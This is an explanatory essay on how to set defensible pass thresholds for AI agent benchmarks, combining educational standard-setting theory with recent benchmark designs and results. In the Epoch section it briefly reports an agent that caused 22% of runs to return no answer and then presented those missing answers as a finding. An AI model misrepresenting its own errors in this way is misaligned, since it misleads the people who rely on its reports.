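# Setting defensible pass thresholds for AI agent task evaluations

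## What a pass threshold is

A pass threshold is the line that separates acceptable from unacceptable work in an evaluation. People who build examinations have long had to set such thresholds, and their methods are called standard setting. Evaluators of AI agents now have to do the same. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The work it hands in, such as a report, a code patch or a spreadsheet, is the deliverable. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a procedure for scoring the deliverables. An automated grader is a program or a second AI model that does the scoring in place of a person.

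In an invented example, a consultancy gives an agent a folder of sales data and asks for a report on the market for home heat pumps in one country. A grader checks the report against 20 criteria, worth one point each, and it earns 17. It loses two points for minor faults, a chart without units and an undated source. It loses the third for giving the size of the market as €4.2 billion when the correct figure is €2.4 billion. Does the report pass?

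### Standard, rubric, score and cut score

We can't tell whether a report that scores seventeen out of twenty is good enough until we know what it is for. If the consultancy plans to send it straight to a client, good enough might mean that the client can act on the figures without checking them. If an analyst will review it first, good enough might mean that the analyst can finish the job within an hour. Each of these descriptions of what counts as good enough is called a performance standard. The wrong market size makes the report fail the first standard, but the report could still meet the second, because an analyst who notices the error may need only a minute to correct it.

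A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a grader scores a deliverable. The score is the result for this report, 17. The cut score is the point on the score scale used to apply the performance standard. The report would pass with a cut score of 16 and fail with one of 18.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane distinguished a performance standard from a passing score, also called a cut score. As quoted in Cizek's *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, he treats a performance standard as an idea, the minimum that is adequate for some purpose, and a passing score as the point on the scale that makes the idea usable. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, describes establishing a performance standard as policymaking and setting a cut score as turning that policy into a number. People confuse the two because they rarely do one without the other, and because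 most "standard-setting methods" set cut scores for a standard that somebody has already written.

It is useful to keep the four terms apart because any one of them can be at fault while the rest are sound. Suppose the cut score is 16 and the consultancy is dismayed that the heat pump report passes. Raising the cut score to 18 would reject this report, but it would still accept one whose only fault was the wrong market size, because that report would score 19. Only a cut score of 20 would reject it, and that would also reject a report whose only fault was a chart without units. The problem is the rubric, which gives both faults the same weight. If the grader had overlooked the error and awarded 18, the score would be wrong. And if the consultancy never decided whether its reports go straight to clients, it has no performance standard against which to check the rubric or the cut score.

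The same work can also receive different scores, and the position of the cut score determines whether the difference matters. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, give the example of an essay that one trained scorer considers a high 2 and another a low 3. Their disagreement changes the student's result if the minimum for "proficient" is 3, but not if 2 and 3 fall in the same category.

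Every cut score therefore produces some errors. A false pass accepts work that does not meet the standard, and a false fail rejects work that does. Moving the cut score up or down reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so where to set it depends partly on which error does more harm. Zieky and Perie observe that for airline pilots, passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly worse. In most schools, people disagree about which error is worse because their values differ. Zieky and Perie add that if one of the two errors did no harm, nobody would need a cut score. For example, a consultancy that lost nothing by sending out bad reports could accept every report.

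### One deliverable or the whole agent

A task threshold is the line that a single piece of work, such as the heat pump report, must reach to pass. A buyer deciding whether to use the agent wants to judge it across many tasks, which requires a second line, the suite threshold.

The suite threshold depends on the task threshold, so it has no definite meaning when quoted alone. Suppose the consultancy tries the agent on 100 reports, and 70 pass with a task threshold of 16 points but only 45 pass with a threshold of 18. If the agent is considered fit for use when it passes 60% of its tasks, it qualifies with the first task threshold and fails with the second.

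Multiple-choice examinations mostly avoid this problem. The answer key determines whether each response is right, so examiners only have to set the pass mark for the whole test. Agent deliverables are closer to essays, where someone must first judge how good each response is.

A task threshold determines what happens to a document that already exists, while a suite threshold supports a prediction about work the agent has yet to do, based on a limited sample of tasks. Zieky and Perie point out that any test is only a sample of the questions that could have gone into it, and that a different sample would have given a somewhat different result.

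### Good enough, or better than others

Both kinds of line can be either criterion-referenced or norm-referenced. A criterion-referenced standard compares the work with a description of what is adequate, while a norm-referenced standard compares it with the work of others. Early examiners often used norm-referenced standards. Cizek gives the example of a credentialing examination with the pass mark set one standard deviation below the group's average score. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of candidates pass, however much or little the group knows.

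In 1954 Leo Nedelsky argued that a pass mark should rest on the instructor's judgment of adequate achievement, regardless of how classmates had done. He called such a mark absolute. By the 1970s absolute methods had displaced relative ones in much of educational testing. Professional guidance for licensing and certification now also calls for absolute marks. Owens and Foley (2021), in *Integrating Decision-makers Into the Standard Setting Process*, quote the rule that the pass level should depend on the knowledge and skills an occupation needs and "should not be adjusted to control the number or proportion of persons passing".

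Norm-referenced standards are still useful for some decisions. An employer with time for 20 interviews can reasonably invite the 20 highest scorers. A leaderboard of AI agents similarly helps a buyer who has already decided to use one of them. But rank is poor evidence of adequacy. The best of ten agents may still produce reports that no client should see, and an agent can drop from first place to tenth in six months while its work stays the same.

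Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced standards are less separate than their names suggest. Zieky and Perie hold that all cut scores ultimately rest on norms, because any judgment of what a person should be able to do draws on a sense of what people can do. For example, nobody would require a three-minute mile in a physical education class, because nobody can run one. Zieky and Perie therefore prefer to give panels real performance data so that members don't have to rely on private impressions. The rule in a criterion-referenced standard doesn't compare candidates, but the people who wrote it will have made many such comparisons in deciding what to require.

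### The borderline

People setting a cut score have to think about borderline work or candidates, meaning those that are only just good enough. Thinking about the typical competent candidate doesn't help, because that person would pass under any sensible rule. Zieky and Perie place the borderline between the best performer who deserves to fail and the worst who deserves to pass. Nedelsky's version was the "F-D student", who is between a fail and the lowest passing grade.

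Imagining such a person is hard. Some methods require panelists, the experts who help set a cut score, to predict how a borderline candidate would answer each question. Zieky and Perie call this much harder than evaluating a performance the judge can observe, and they advise a "reality check" against actual test takers' results. Katz, in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition*, cites focus-group studies in which panelists struggled to imagine a group of barely qualified students.

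A panelist who has taught several hundred fourth-graders has some idea of what the weakest adequate reader can do. That idea is coherent because, as Zieky and Perie note, students with similar scores tend to know similar things. There is much less reason to expect this of AI agents. An agent may write a fluent competitive analysis and then misread a column of figures that a trainee would have copied correctly. Two agents that each pass 60 of 100 tasks could have as few as 20 passed tasks in common. A panelist who tries to picture a borderline agent therefore has no familiar type to go on, and two panelists may well picture different agents.

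A borderline deliverable is far easier to picture, because it is a concrete object and an experienced consultant has seen many reports that were only just fit to send. But reports can be borderline for different reasons. One may be mediocre throughout, while another, like the heat pump report, is good almost everywhere and badly wrong in one place. If the performance standard covers only general quality, panelists will have to decide for themselves how to treat the second kind, and their cut scores will differ accordingly.

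### Where standard setting came from

Histories cited by Cizek trace the use of standards in public policy back more than 2,000 years, but the methods in use today are much newer. Nedelsky published his in 1954, and William Angoff and Robert Ebel published theirs in the early 1970s, as tests that compare students with a criterion spread through American education. In 1978 the statistician Gene Glass attacked all standard setting as arbitrary. His criticism drew rebuttals the same year and did not slow the practice. By 1986 Ronald Berk had catalogued 38 methods, though Cizek estimates that three or four account for nearly all applications.

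Schools created much of the demand for pass thresholds. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every US state to test mathematics and reading in grades 3 to 8, as Ricker recounts. Licensing bodies had a different reason to set thresholds, since the stated purpose of a licence is to protect the public. Kane argues from this purpose that the passing score on a licensing examination should rest on what practice requires. The American Board of Radiology's certification examinations are an example from medicine. According to Babcock, in *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams*, volunteers who already hold the board's certificate first define what a qualified candidate knows and can do, and then judge how difficult the questions are.

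A panel of this kind usually has 10 to 15 members, a range that Zieky and Perie draw from research. For a school test, most of them are teachers who know both the subject and the pupils. For a graduation test, the organizers may add people from the universities and employers that will receive the graduates. Cizek advises choosing stakeholders with relevant knowledge, and as many as resources allow, because a larger panel usually gives a more stable average. Panelists often take the test themselves before they judge it. Zieky and Perie calculate that setting cut scores for reading and mathematics in six grades would take 312 panelist-days, plus 96 days of staff time.

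The panel only recommends a cut score. A board or ministry decides whether to adopt, change or reject it, and a difference of a few points can greatly affect the pass rate. Owens and Foley show figures that one IT certification programme might give its board. At the chosen cut score of 38, 59% of candidates pass. Two standard errors lower, at 35, the pass rate would be 72%, and two standard errors higher, at 41, it would be 41%.

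The board may move the threshold if it judges one kind of error worse than the other, but it should not do so to reach a quota. In practice these reasons can be hard to tell apart, because Owens and Foley also recommend showing the board projected pass rates before it decides. Their safeguard is a written rationale for any departure from the panel's recommendation.

### What the testing Standards require

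The main professional code in this area is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Its forerunner was a set of technical recommendations that the American Psychological Association (APA) issued in 1954, according to the *Joint Standards Revision Survey*. The APA has published the *Standards* jointly with the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) since 1966. The current edition dates from 2014 and has been free to read since March 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. A revision is under way.

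The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (Spanish translation, AERA, 2018) has three numbered standards specifically on cut scores. Under Standard 5.21, whoever sets a cut score must document their reasons and procedure. For a panel, the record should cover who the members were, how the organizers chose and trained them, what feedback they received and whether they could confer. It should also report how much their judgments differed and, where feasible, how much the cut score would probably change if a comparable panel repeated the process.

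Standard 5.22 requires organizers to design the process so that panelists can apply their knowledge and experience in a reasonable way. According to the accompanying comment, this is easier when panelists consider kinds of performance they already know and have clear ideas about, and harder when the test only distantly resembles the real use of the skill. Agent evaluations can make this easier by using tasks that resemble the work panelists already judge. Consultants, for example, judge market reports at work, but not multiple-choice questions about them.

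A test also needs to be precise near its cut score. The 1999 edition, quoted in NCME's *Standard setting II* (2025), called for the standard error of measurement near each cut score and an estimate of how many examinees would land in the same category on two applications of the procedure. The equivalent for an agent would be to run it twice on the same tasks and count how often the verdict stays the same. Zieky and Perie put the lower limit for a pass-fail decision at 50% agreement, which is no better than flipping a coin.

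Under Standard 5.23, data on how test performance relates to the relevant outcome should inform the cut score where feasible and appropriate. If a school mathematics test is supposed to show readiness for university mathematics, for example, the examiners might compare test scores with later course grades. Many licensing bodies cannot make a similar comparison, in part because the people they fail never go on to practise. The consultancy can make one by having senior analysts check every figure in both the rejected and the accepted reports, then seeing whether reports that scored 18 needed fewer corrections than reports that scored 15.

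## Whether a pass threshold can be more than arbitrary

A consultancy can follow the testing *Standards* fully and still struggle to explain why its cut score is 16 rather than 15 or 17. Glass (1976) argued in *Standards and Criteria* that nobody could explain such a choice for any test. Measurement specialists were still responding to his 1978 article on the subject more than twenty years later.

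### Glass's argument

Glass starts from the premise that competence is continuous. For most skills, we can imagine a scale from no ability to obvious excellence, with people at every point along it.

He then argues that no point on the scale marks the minimum. Whatever minimum typing speed above zero we set for secretaries, some people who type more slowly could still do the job, and the number of exceptions to allow is itself an arbitrary choice. Toxicologists once had a similar idea, the "minimal lethal dose". They abandoned it in the 1920s because no poison has a dose that kills nearly every animal of a species while a slightly smaller dose kills none.

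His last premise is that people who try to name a minimum disagree. Experts told him they required two-thirds, 70% or 90% of answers to be correct, and they had little reason for their figures beyond temperament. Formal methods also gave inconsistent minimums in a study by Andrew and Hecht, where the same eight judges set the minimum for one examination at 69% of the questions by one method and 46% by another.

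Glass concluded that every cut score is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". The second description applies even to statistical methods that seem to avoid judgment, such as choosing the cut score with the lowest weighted total of errors. Suppose the consultancy checks its 100 heat pump reports and finds that a cut score of 16 gives 14 false passes and 3 false fails, while a cut score of 18 gives 4 false passes and 18 false fails. If both errors count equally, 16 is better, with 17 errors against 22. If a false pass counts three times as much as a false fail, 18 is better, with a weighted total of 30 against 45. The choice of cut score therefore depends on someone's judgment of how much worse a false pass is than a false fail.

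Another method is to choose the threshold that leads to the best results later. In 1972, J. H. Block taught algebra to groups of eighth-graders until they reached 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% on a test. Block concluded that 95% was best for later achievement and 85% was best for the pupils' attitude to algebra. A school choosing between the two would have to decide how much attitude matters compared with achievement.

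Glass recommended comparison instead, because we can tell whether reading has improved or declined even if we don't know whether its level is good enough. He also preferred making small changes over adopting new definitions. When a Florida school district adopted a new definition of which pupils needed special classes, so many moved into ordinary classrooms that the district reversed the decision within about a month. Glass would have lowered the proportion of pupils in special classes from 10% to 7% or 8% and watched what happened. He admitted that comparison raises the original problem in another form, because someone must still decide how large a decline calls for action.

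### Which premise each reply denies

According to Shepard's *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980), James Popham's reply to Glass became the most widely adopted. Popham argued that a cut score can be a matter of judgment without being capricious. He could accept all three of Glass's premises, because he denied only that they make cut scores capricious. Similarly, nothing special happens at 51 on a road with a speed limit of 50, but an engineer who has studied the road can give reasons for 50 that would not support 90.

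Shepard accepted the distinction but did not think it refuted Glass. However carefully a panel sets a cut score, candidates just above and just below it are almost indistinguishable. A good test can separate only candidates well above the cut score from those well below it. On this view, the consultancy can defend treating a report that scores 19 differently from one that scores 10, but it can't claim that a 16 is better than a 15 in any way that matters to a client.

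Ronald Hambleton challenged the premise about disagreement, arguing that methods give different results, such as 69% and 46%, because they define mastery differently. Shepard objected that the people who use the results can't see this. A school board receives a number labelled "minimal competence" whichever method produced it, and can't tell which definition it has chosen. Hambleton's argument also doesn't address the disagreement among judges who use the same method, which Shepard considered the more fundamental problem.

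The philosopher Michael Scriven granted that existing methods were arbitrary but, by Glass's account, thought that having no standards would cause more injustice and ineptitude than having arbitrary ones. Popham and Hambleton made similar arguments. In this reply, they dispute only the advice to do without cut scores, not the premises behind it. In *Cut scores and democracy*, the historian Dorn summarizes Scriven and Popham as defending cut scores because they can be used to improve education, though he doubts that his summary is entirely fair to them.

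Whether a flawed standard is better than none depends on the case. Shepard wanted evidence that people would make pass-fail decisions even without the test, and that the benefits of a standard outweigh the harm from its errors. The consultancy meets the first condition, since each report either goes to the client or doesn't. A researcher who wants to know whether this year's agent is better than last year's doesn't, and can compare average scores instead.

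Kane later challenged the premise that nothing marks the minimum. Competence may be continuous, but the purpose of a decision sometimes limits where the line can be drawn. If a job regularly involves lifting 50 pounds, an employer can reasonably require new workers to do it safely. US courts threw out height and weight rules for police officers and firefighters because employers could not show that the job required them, but one court accepted a minimum height for pilots, who have to see out of the cockpit and reach the controls. By contrast, some high school graduates will need calculus and others little more than arithmetic, so Kane considers any cut score on a mathematics graduation test "necessarily quite arbitrary".

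Kane's reply is the most useful for agent evaluations, because it helps identify which thresholds will be easy to defend. If a client will act on the market size without checking it, a report with the wrong figure is unacceptable regardless of anyone's taste. Knowing how the client will use the report is little help in deciding how many untidy charts to tolerate. A suite threshold such as "passes 60% of its tasks" is harder still to justify, unless someone can explain what goes wrong at 55%.

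### A boundary to find or a decision to make

This dispute reflects two different ideas of what a cut score is. Early researchers often treated it as an estimate. According to the measurement specialist Richard Jaeger, whom Cizek quotes, they assumed that "there is a 'right answer'" and that their task was to find it. On this view, each panelist's judgment contains some error, and the average of many judgments should be close to the true value.

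Jaeger came to believe that no correct cut score exists, except perhaps in the minds of the judges. That view is now common. *Using the Results of Multiple Standard Setting Methods to Inform Policy* (2017) cites earlier research for the position that there is no true cut score. A larger panel still gives a more stable average, but there is no true value for the average to approach.

Cizek defines standard setting without assuming that a true threshold exists. In his definition, it means properly following a prescribed, rational system of rules that produces a number, which he compares to due process in law. A court can show that a burglar had a hearing, that the judge followed the rules and that similar offenders received similar sentences, even though it can't prove that eight years is the true sentence. Similarly, the consultancy could defend its threshold of 16 by showing that qualified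 people reached it by applying a reasonable procedure consistently.

Due process is necessary for a defensible threshold, but the weakness of this account is that a proper procedure can still produce a useless threshold. Shepard describes a New Jersey mathematics test that was supposed to identify pupils who lacked basic skills. Teachers sorted pupils into those who had mastered the subject and those who had not, and a statistical rule then chose the cut score that best separated the two groups, but every pupil passed at that score.

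### Procedural, internal and external evidence

Kane divides the evidence for a cut score into three kinds, and an agent evaluation can supply all of them. Procedural evidence concerns how people set the cut score. Much of it comes from the record that the testing *Standards* require, and Cizek also asks for evidence that the panelists understood the method and had a clear definition of borderline work. For the heat pump reports, the record would include the performance standard, the rubric and the sample reports the panelists read. Procedural evidence is the easiest kind to collect and the least conclusive, because it can't show whether the cut score is sensible.

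Internal evidence concerns whether the result is consistent. The consultancy could ask a second panel to set a cut score for the same rubric without seeing the first panel's work. If one panel chooses 16 and the other 17, the verdict changes for every report that scores exactly 16. The share of reports with that score, which could be 2 in 100 or 20 in 100, matters more than the one-point gap.

However, Ricker points out that discussion and performance data bring panelists closer together, so their agreement may result from the procedure and no longer reflect what each of them believes. Organizers can guard against this by having panelists write down their judgments before they talk and reporting how far apart those first judgments were.

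External evidence comes from comparing the verdicts with something outside the procedure, such as how the work performs in use. For a market report, that could be whether the client accepts it without sending it back, and for a code patch, whether the project's maintainers merge and keep it.

Client acceptance is an imperfect check too, because a client may not notice that the market size is wrong until the money is spent, if at all. Some reports that score 14 will satisfy their clients and some that score 19 will not, so somebody still has to choose a threshold within the overlap. Glass's deeper objection to checking one cut score against another was that somebody had to set the other one too. Clients who accept a report have also applied a standard of their own. But the consultancy wants its threshold to predict the client's decision, and it loses money when the prediction is wrong. For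 this purpose, that decision is better evidence than a second panel's opinion, provided the consultancy also counts errors discovered later.

### Why the panel does not have the last word

Panelists know what good work looks like, but that doesn't settle how many false fails are worth accepting to avoid one false pass. Kane leaves that decision to policymakers, which is why the panel only recommends a cut score. *A System of Performance Standards* (2016) describes the board's role as a policy review of whether the cut scores are coherent, consistent and workable, and what their consequences will be.

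The division also makes it harder to disguise a policy choice as a technical one. Shepard recounts that the committee for a landscape architecture licence switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's because the state boards expected more candidates to pass. The change of method hid that policy choice from the public. Georgia made a similar choice more openly. When too few candidates passed its certification test during a teacher shortage, officials discarded the cut score and set another that would supply the teachers they needed, and the public could see who had made the decision and why. Shepard thought it sensible to consider pass rates openly where competence is uncertain.

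At the consultancy, senior analysts could recommend a cut score and the partner who answers to clients could adopt it. The company that sells the agent should do neither, because it benefits whenever the agent passes.

### Fixing the line before the results

Anyone who sets a threshold after seeing the results can choose one that gives the verdict they want, even without meaning to. Nedelsky saw this risk in 1954. His method includes an adjustment that makes the pass mark stricter or more lenient, and he wanted instructors to agree on it "certainly before the students' scores are known". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, also recommends that evaluators define thresholds before they run an evaluation. For full credit, developers must disclose whether they did.

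This seems to conflict with the practice of showing boards projected pass rates. The conflict is mild when thousands of people take a test, because nobody can tell from a pass rate of 59% who passed. It becomes serious with only three agents, because anyone who sees the scores can work out which agents would pass at each possible threshold. An evaluator who needs realistic data can use results from older agents that are not being evaluated.

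In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents can work for a requested length of time, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. Eleven of the benchmarks had their own rule for passing a task, and the other seven gave only a score. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not set pass marks for those seven, partly because any mark they picked "would also be picked after the grades were known".

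The choice of suite threshold could change which agents pass. On PPTArena, one of the seven tests, agents edit PowerPoint files. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 averaged 48.7% on it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 64.0%. A suite threshold of 45% would pass all three agents, and a threshold of 50% would fail only Fable.

The study didn't need pass marks because it only tested whether more time improved the work. It compared each task's score at the longest requested duration with its score at the shortest, and found an improvement on about a quarter of tasks. Glass recommended this kind of comparison. A buyer who must accept or reject a deliverable still needs a pass mark.

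Ofengenden and Andriushchenko needed a threshold for whether a run was on time. They counted a run as on time if it lasted between 0.95 and 1.05 times the requested duration, after applying a looser threshold of 0.8 to 1.25 to some of Fable's earlier runs. Under the stricter threshold, Astra was on time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. They also reported how far each agent's runs typically were from the requested duration. This measure needs no threshold, and it ranks the agents in the same order. When an evaluator has to set or change a threshold late, a check like this can show whether the conclusion depends on the threshold.

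### Tests of a defensible threshold

No threshold can meet a demand for proof that 16 is the true minimum. It is reasonable to ask the following of one instead:

1. **Need.** Somebody has to make a pass-fail decision, and a score or a comparison would not be enough.
2. **Purpose.** The performance standard describes a real use of the work, and the evaluator can name the harm that substandard work would cause.
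3. **Procedure.** Qualified people set the cut score by a method they understood, and left a record that an outsider can check.
4. **Stability.** A second panel, working separately, would change few of the verdicts.
5. **Outcomes.** Work that passes does better in use than work that fails.
6. **Responsibility.** A named person or body, with no stake in the agent's success, adopted the line and explained how it weighed false passes against false fails.
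7. **Timing.** That person or body fixed the line before seeing the results of the agents under test, or disclosed that it did not.

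## How agent benchmarks now decide that work is acceptable

Developers of agent benchmarks usually write the pass rule themselves, without a panel to recommend it or a board to adopt it. These rules differ mainly in how they treat a deliverable that is good in most parts and bad in one. A compensatory rule lets strong parts offset weak ones, while a conjunctive rule requires every part to meet its own minimum. Several benchmarks combine the two.

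### Every test must pass

SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks released in 2023, has the simplest rule. Each task gives the agent a problem reported in a public software project and the code as it stood before a human developer fixed it. The agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and a program runs two groups of tests on it. The first group failed before the human's fix and passed after it, so they show whether the patch solves the problem. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch breaks anything else. A patch passes only if it passes every test in both groups. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that developers screened for unfair tests, and the harder SWE-bench Pro keep this rule.

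The rule needs no cut score between 0 and 100% because a patch that fails a sound test either leaves the problem unsolved or causes a new one. But a patch can pass every test and still be rejected by the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, asked maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reported that the maintainers would have turned down about half of them. METR adjusted this estimate for the maintainers' general strictness, which it gauged by having them review human patches that their projects had already merged.

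METR's study shows that passing the tests and being acceptable to the project are different standards. Tests check what the code does, while a maintainer also has to consider whether other people can read it and build on it. The study doesn't show that the agents were unable to produce mergeable patches, because they had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human contributors normally do.

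### A high average with a floor

Most office work has no tests to run. For *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 77 everyday requests, such as planning a trip or comparing products, and wrote success criteria for each before any agent attempted it. A rubric divides each deliverable into an average of about four components, and an AI model scores each from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the component is missing or badly deficient, 3 means it partly does what the user needs, and 5 means it fully does. The overall score is the weighted average of these scores, as a percentage of the maximum. A deliverable passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no component scores below 3.

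Suppose the heat pump report has four equally weighted components: market size, competitors, recommendations and presentation. If it earns 5 on three of them and 2 on market size, it scores exactly 85% but fails because of the floor. If market size gets a 3 instead, the report scores 90% and passes. A report that earns 4 on everything scores 80% and fails. The rule can therefore pass a report with one half-finished component and fail one with slight shortcomings throughout, which may or may not be what a client wants.

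Huang and colleagues explain the floor by saying that strong components should not hide a deficient one. They explain that 85% equals an average component score of 4.25, so a deliverable has to be better than "good" on average and reach the top description on a substantial part of the rubric. This doesn't explain why they set the line at 4.25 rather than 4 or 4.5.

Programs check things like arithmetic, and an AI model checks claims against the web pages that the agent cites. A failed check doesn't automatically fail the deliverable, but goes to the model that scores the components. A stricter design was considered and rejected because some failures, such as a cited page that won't load, may matter very little to the person who asked for the work.

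### Rejection for one serious fault

Other benchmarks do reject work for a single fault. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three agents on 70 management consulting tasks. Former consultants scored each response 0 (fail), 1 (poor), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (strong) on five criteria: data accuracy, reasoning, relevance, execution of calculations and similar operations, and format. Each task also had its own set of about 15 yes-or-no checks. A response passes if no criterion scores 0, the five scores average at least 2.5, and the response meets at least 80% of the checks.

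The first condition exists because a zero represents a catastrophic failure, which a good average should not be able to cancel. Asthana and colleagues offer no comparable reason for 2.5 or 80%. The rule accepted 29 of 210 responses. Another 57 had at least one zero, but all of them also failed on the average or on the checks, so the 2.5 and 80% thresholds alone would have produced the same verdicts.

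The required average of 2.5 led the rule to reject thirteen responses that scored 2 ("acceptable") or better on all five criteria and passed enough checks. Five whole-number scores must total at least 13 to average 2.5, and five 2s total only 10. The rule could also accept a response that is poor on one criterion, because four 3s and a 1 total 13, though none of the 29 accepted responses got through that way.

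One of the consulting tasks shows why some faults should fail a response on their own. A client must choose between a fixed freight contract for $9.9 million and buying at market rates. An agent that takes the fuel price from the client's own file gets a market cost of $8.19 million and recommends the market. But that price is a placeholder, and company policy requires the current one. At the current price of $620 a ton, the market cost is $9.97 million and the fixed contract is cheaper. A response to a task with 15 checks can fail three and still meet the 80% line, and the final recommendation counts no more than any other check. The rule therefore relies on the consultants' scores to catch a response whose only error is the decision.

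*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the veto explicit. Certain failures, called fatal gates, set the score of a final package to zero whatever else it contains. The benchmark's 11 projects, which include financial due diligence and drug safety reporting, contain 150 subtasks, and agents build later work on their own earlier files. Criteria for the final package carry whole-number weights between 1 and 10. Some add points for meeting a requirement, and others subtract points for a specified failure. The score is the net total as a percentage of the points available, so a package that earns 160 of 200 points and loses 14 in penalties scores 73. Two of the 77 packages in the study scored zero, presumably because a gate applied.

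Liu and colleagues count a final package as a pass at 75 and a subtask at 90, and give no reason for either number. They warn that the subtask pass rate measures how often intermediate work scores highly, which is different from a client accepting the final package. For example, Claude Opus 5's package for a forensic investigation scored 84, above the threshold of 75. But it scored only 60 on the criteria for whether the package as a whole was ready to hand over, because it left the recipient unsure which authorizations were outstanding and in what order to review and issue the report. A fatal gate catches only failures listed in advance, so high scores elsewhere can still offset other failures in the average.

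### A score with a meaning in words

A different approach is to define a point on the scale by what a user would do with the work. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 178 requests that people had sent to a scientific AI service. Three AI judges scored the results from 0 to 10. The rubric defines 8 as work that "a domain scientist would accept" with minor edits, and reserves 9 and 10 for publishable work.

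This description is closer to a performance standard than a bare 85% is, because a scientist can dispute it or check whether it fits a deliverable that scored 8. But graders may not apply it as scientists would. No human scored any of the 1,602 runs, and the three AI judges disagreed. Two gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averages of at least 8, while the third gave no model an average that high.

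An average of 8 also doesn't show that most reports score at least 8. If five reports score 10 and five score 6, the average is 8, but half of them fall below the line. The highest average in the study, 8.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore doesn't mean that a scientist would accept its typical deliverable. Brueckner and colleagues also asked judges more directly whether the scientist who sent the request would be satisfied with no follow-up, which is a stricter standard than acceptance with minor edits. A majority of judges said yes for 40% of all runs. The strictest judge said yes for 22% and the most lenient for 49%.

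### An employer's own standard

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the standard as the one Epoch applies to its employees. The rubric lists what Epoch would expect of a human's work, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent.

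The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong and colleagues call that a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every deliverable if an employee had submitted it, and somebody would have had to find and fix each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A research organization can't publish a report with that error, however good the rest is.

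In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the employee standard either.

Epoch can defend its pass threshold more easily than the other benchmarks can defend theirs, because it knows what the work is for, already makes accept-or-reject decisions about such work, and bears the consequences when a decision is wrong. But the standard is specific to Epoch. Another employer might accept a cluttered chart that Epoch's designers would send back.

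The claim that no model met the standard also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. "Most of the time" is itself a suite threshold, though nobody has put a number on it. Dropping tasks that agents have mastered keeps a test informative about what they can't do, but it also makes a score of zero passes poor evidence about how much of Epoch's work agents could take over.

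### Cost, repeatability and openness

These rules have gaps, but most are more practical than convening experts. A panel to set school cut scores can take hundreds of working days. In K-Bench, the judges made 4,806 assessments for $997, or about 21 cents each, and opened an average of four output files per assessment. Running a software project's tests usually costs even less. Epoch's approach is the exception because people have to assemble realistic tasks and know what good work on them looks like.

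Automated rules also give fairly consistent results. When Huang and colleagues had their AI judge score one agent's 77 deliverables five times, the average stayed between 85.5% and 86.3%. Scores for individual deliverables varied more, with a typical spread of 1.4 percentage points, so one that scores 85.5% could easily fail if scored again.

Time affects scores more than chance does when work relies on live web pages. Huang and colleagues rescored a fixed set of deliverables after 30 days, and the average fell from 69% to 61% because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. They regard this as a proper feature of the benchmark, since outdated prices are of little use to a traveller. However, it means that a pass shows only that the work was acceptable when it was scored.

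Openness may be the most valuable of these advantages. A reader who dislikes a published rule can often apply another. K-Bench's tasks are private because users submitted them, but its full rubric is public. Liu and colleagues publish the score of every final package, and Huang and colleagues report how moving the cutoff affects their results.

### What happens when the cutoff moves

The EverydayBench test used 1,463 runs from 19 agents, each a model combined with the software that operates it. Every agent attempted all 77 tasks. Huang and colleagues kept the floor of 3 and raised the minimum overall score from 75% to 95% in five-point steps. The table gives the percentage of deliverables that pass at each cutoff, for all runs and for three of the agents. The last column compares the agents' ranking at each cutoff with their ranking at 85%, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no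 relation.

| Minimum overall score | All runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol (high effort) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Rank correlation with 85% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9 | 85.7 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.1 | 75.3 | 58.4 | 50.7 | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.7 | 54.5 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 1.000 |
| 90% | 18.4 | 33.8 | 19.5 | 29.9 | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.4 | 11.7 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 0.868 |

The pass rate falls by a factor of seven from the loosest cutoff to the strictest. Lowering the cutoff from 85% to 80% would pass another 181 deliverables, and raising it to 90% would fail 195 that now pass. We should expect shifts this large when so much of the work scores close to the cutoff. Among four of the strongest agents, 57% of components scored below 5, but nearly three-quarters of those earned a 4.

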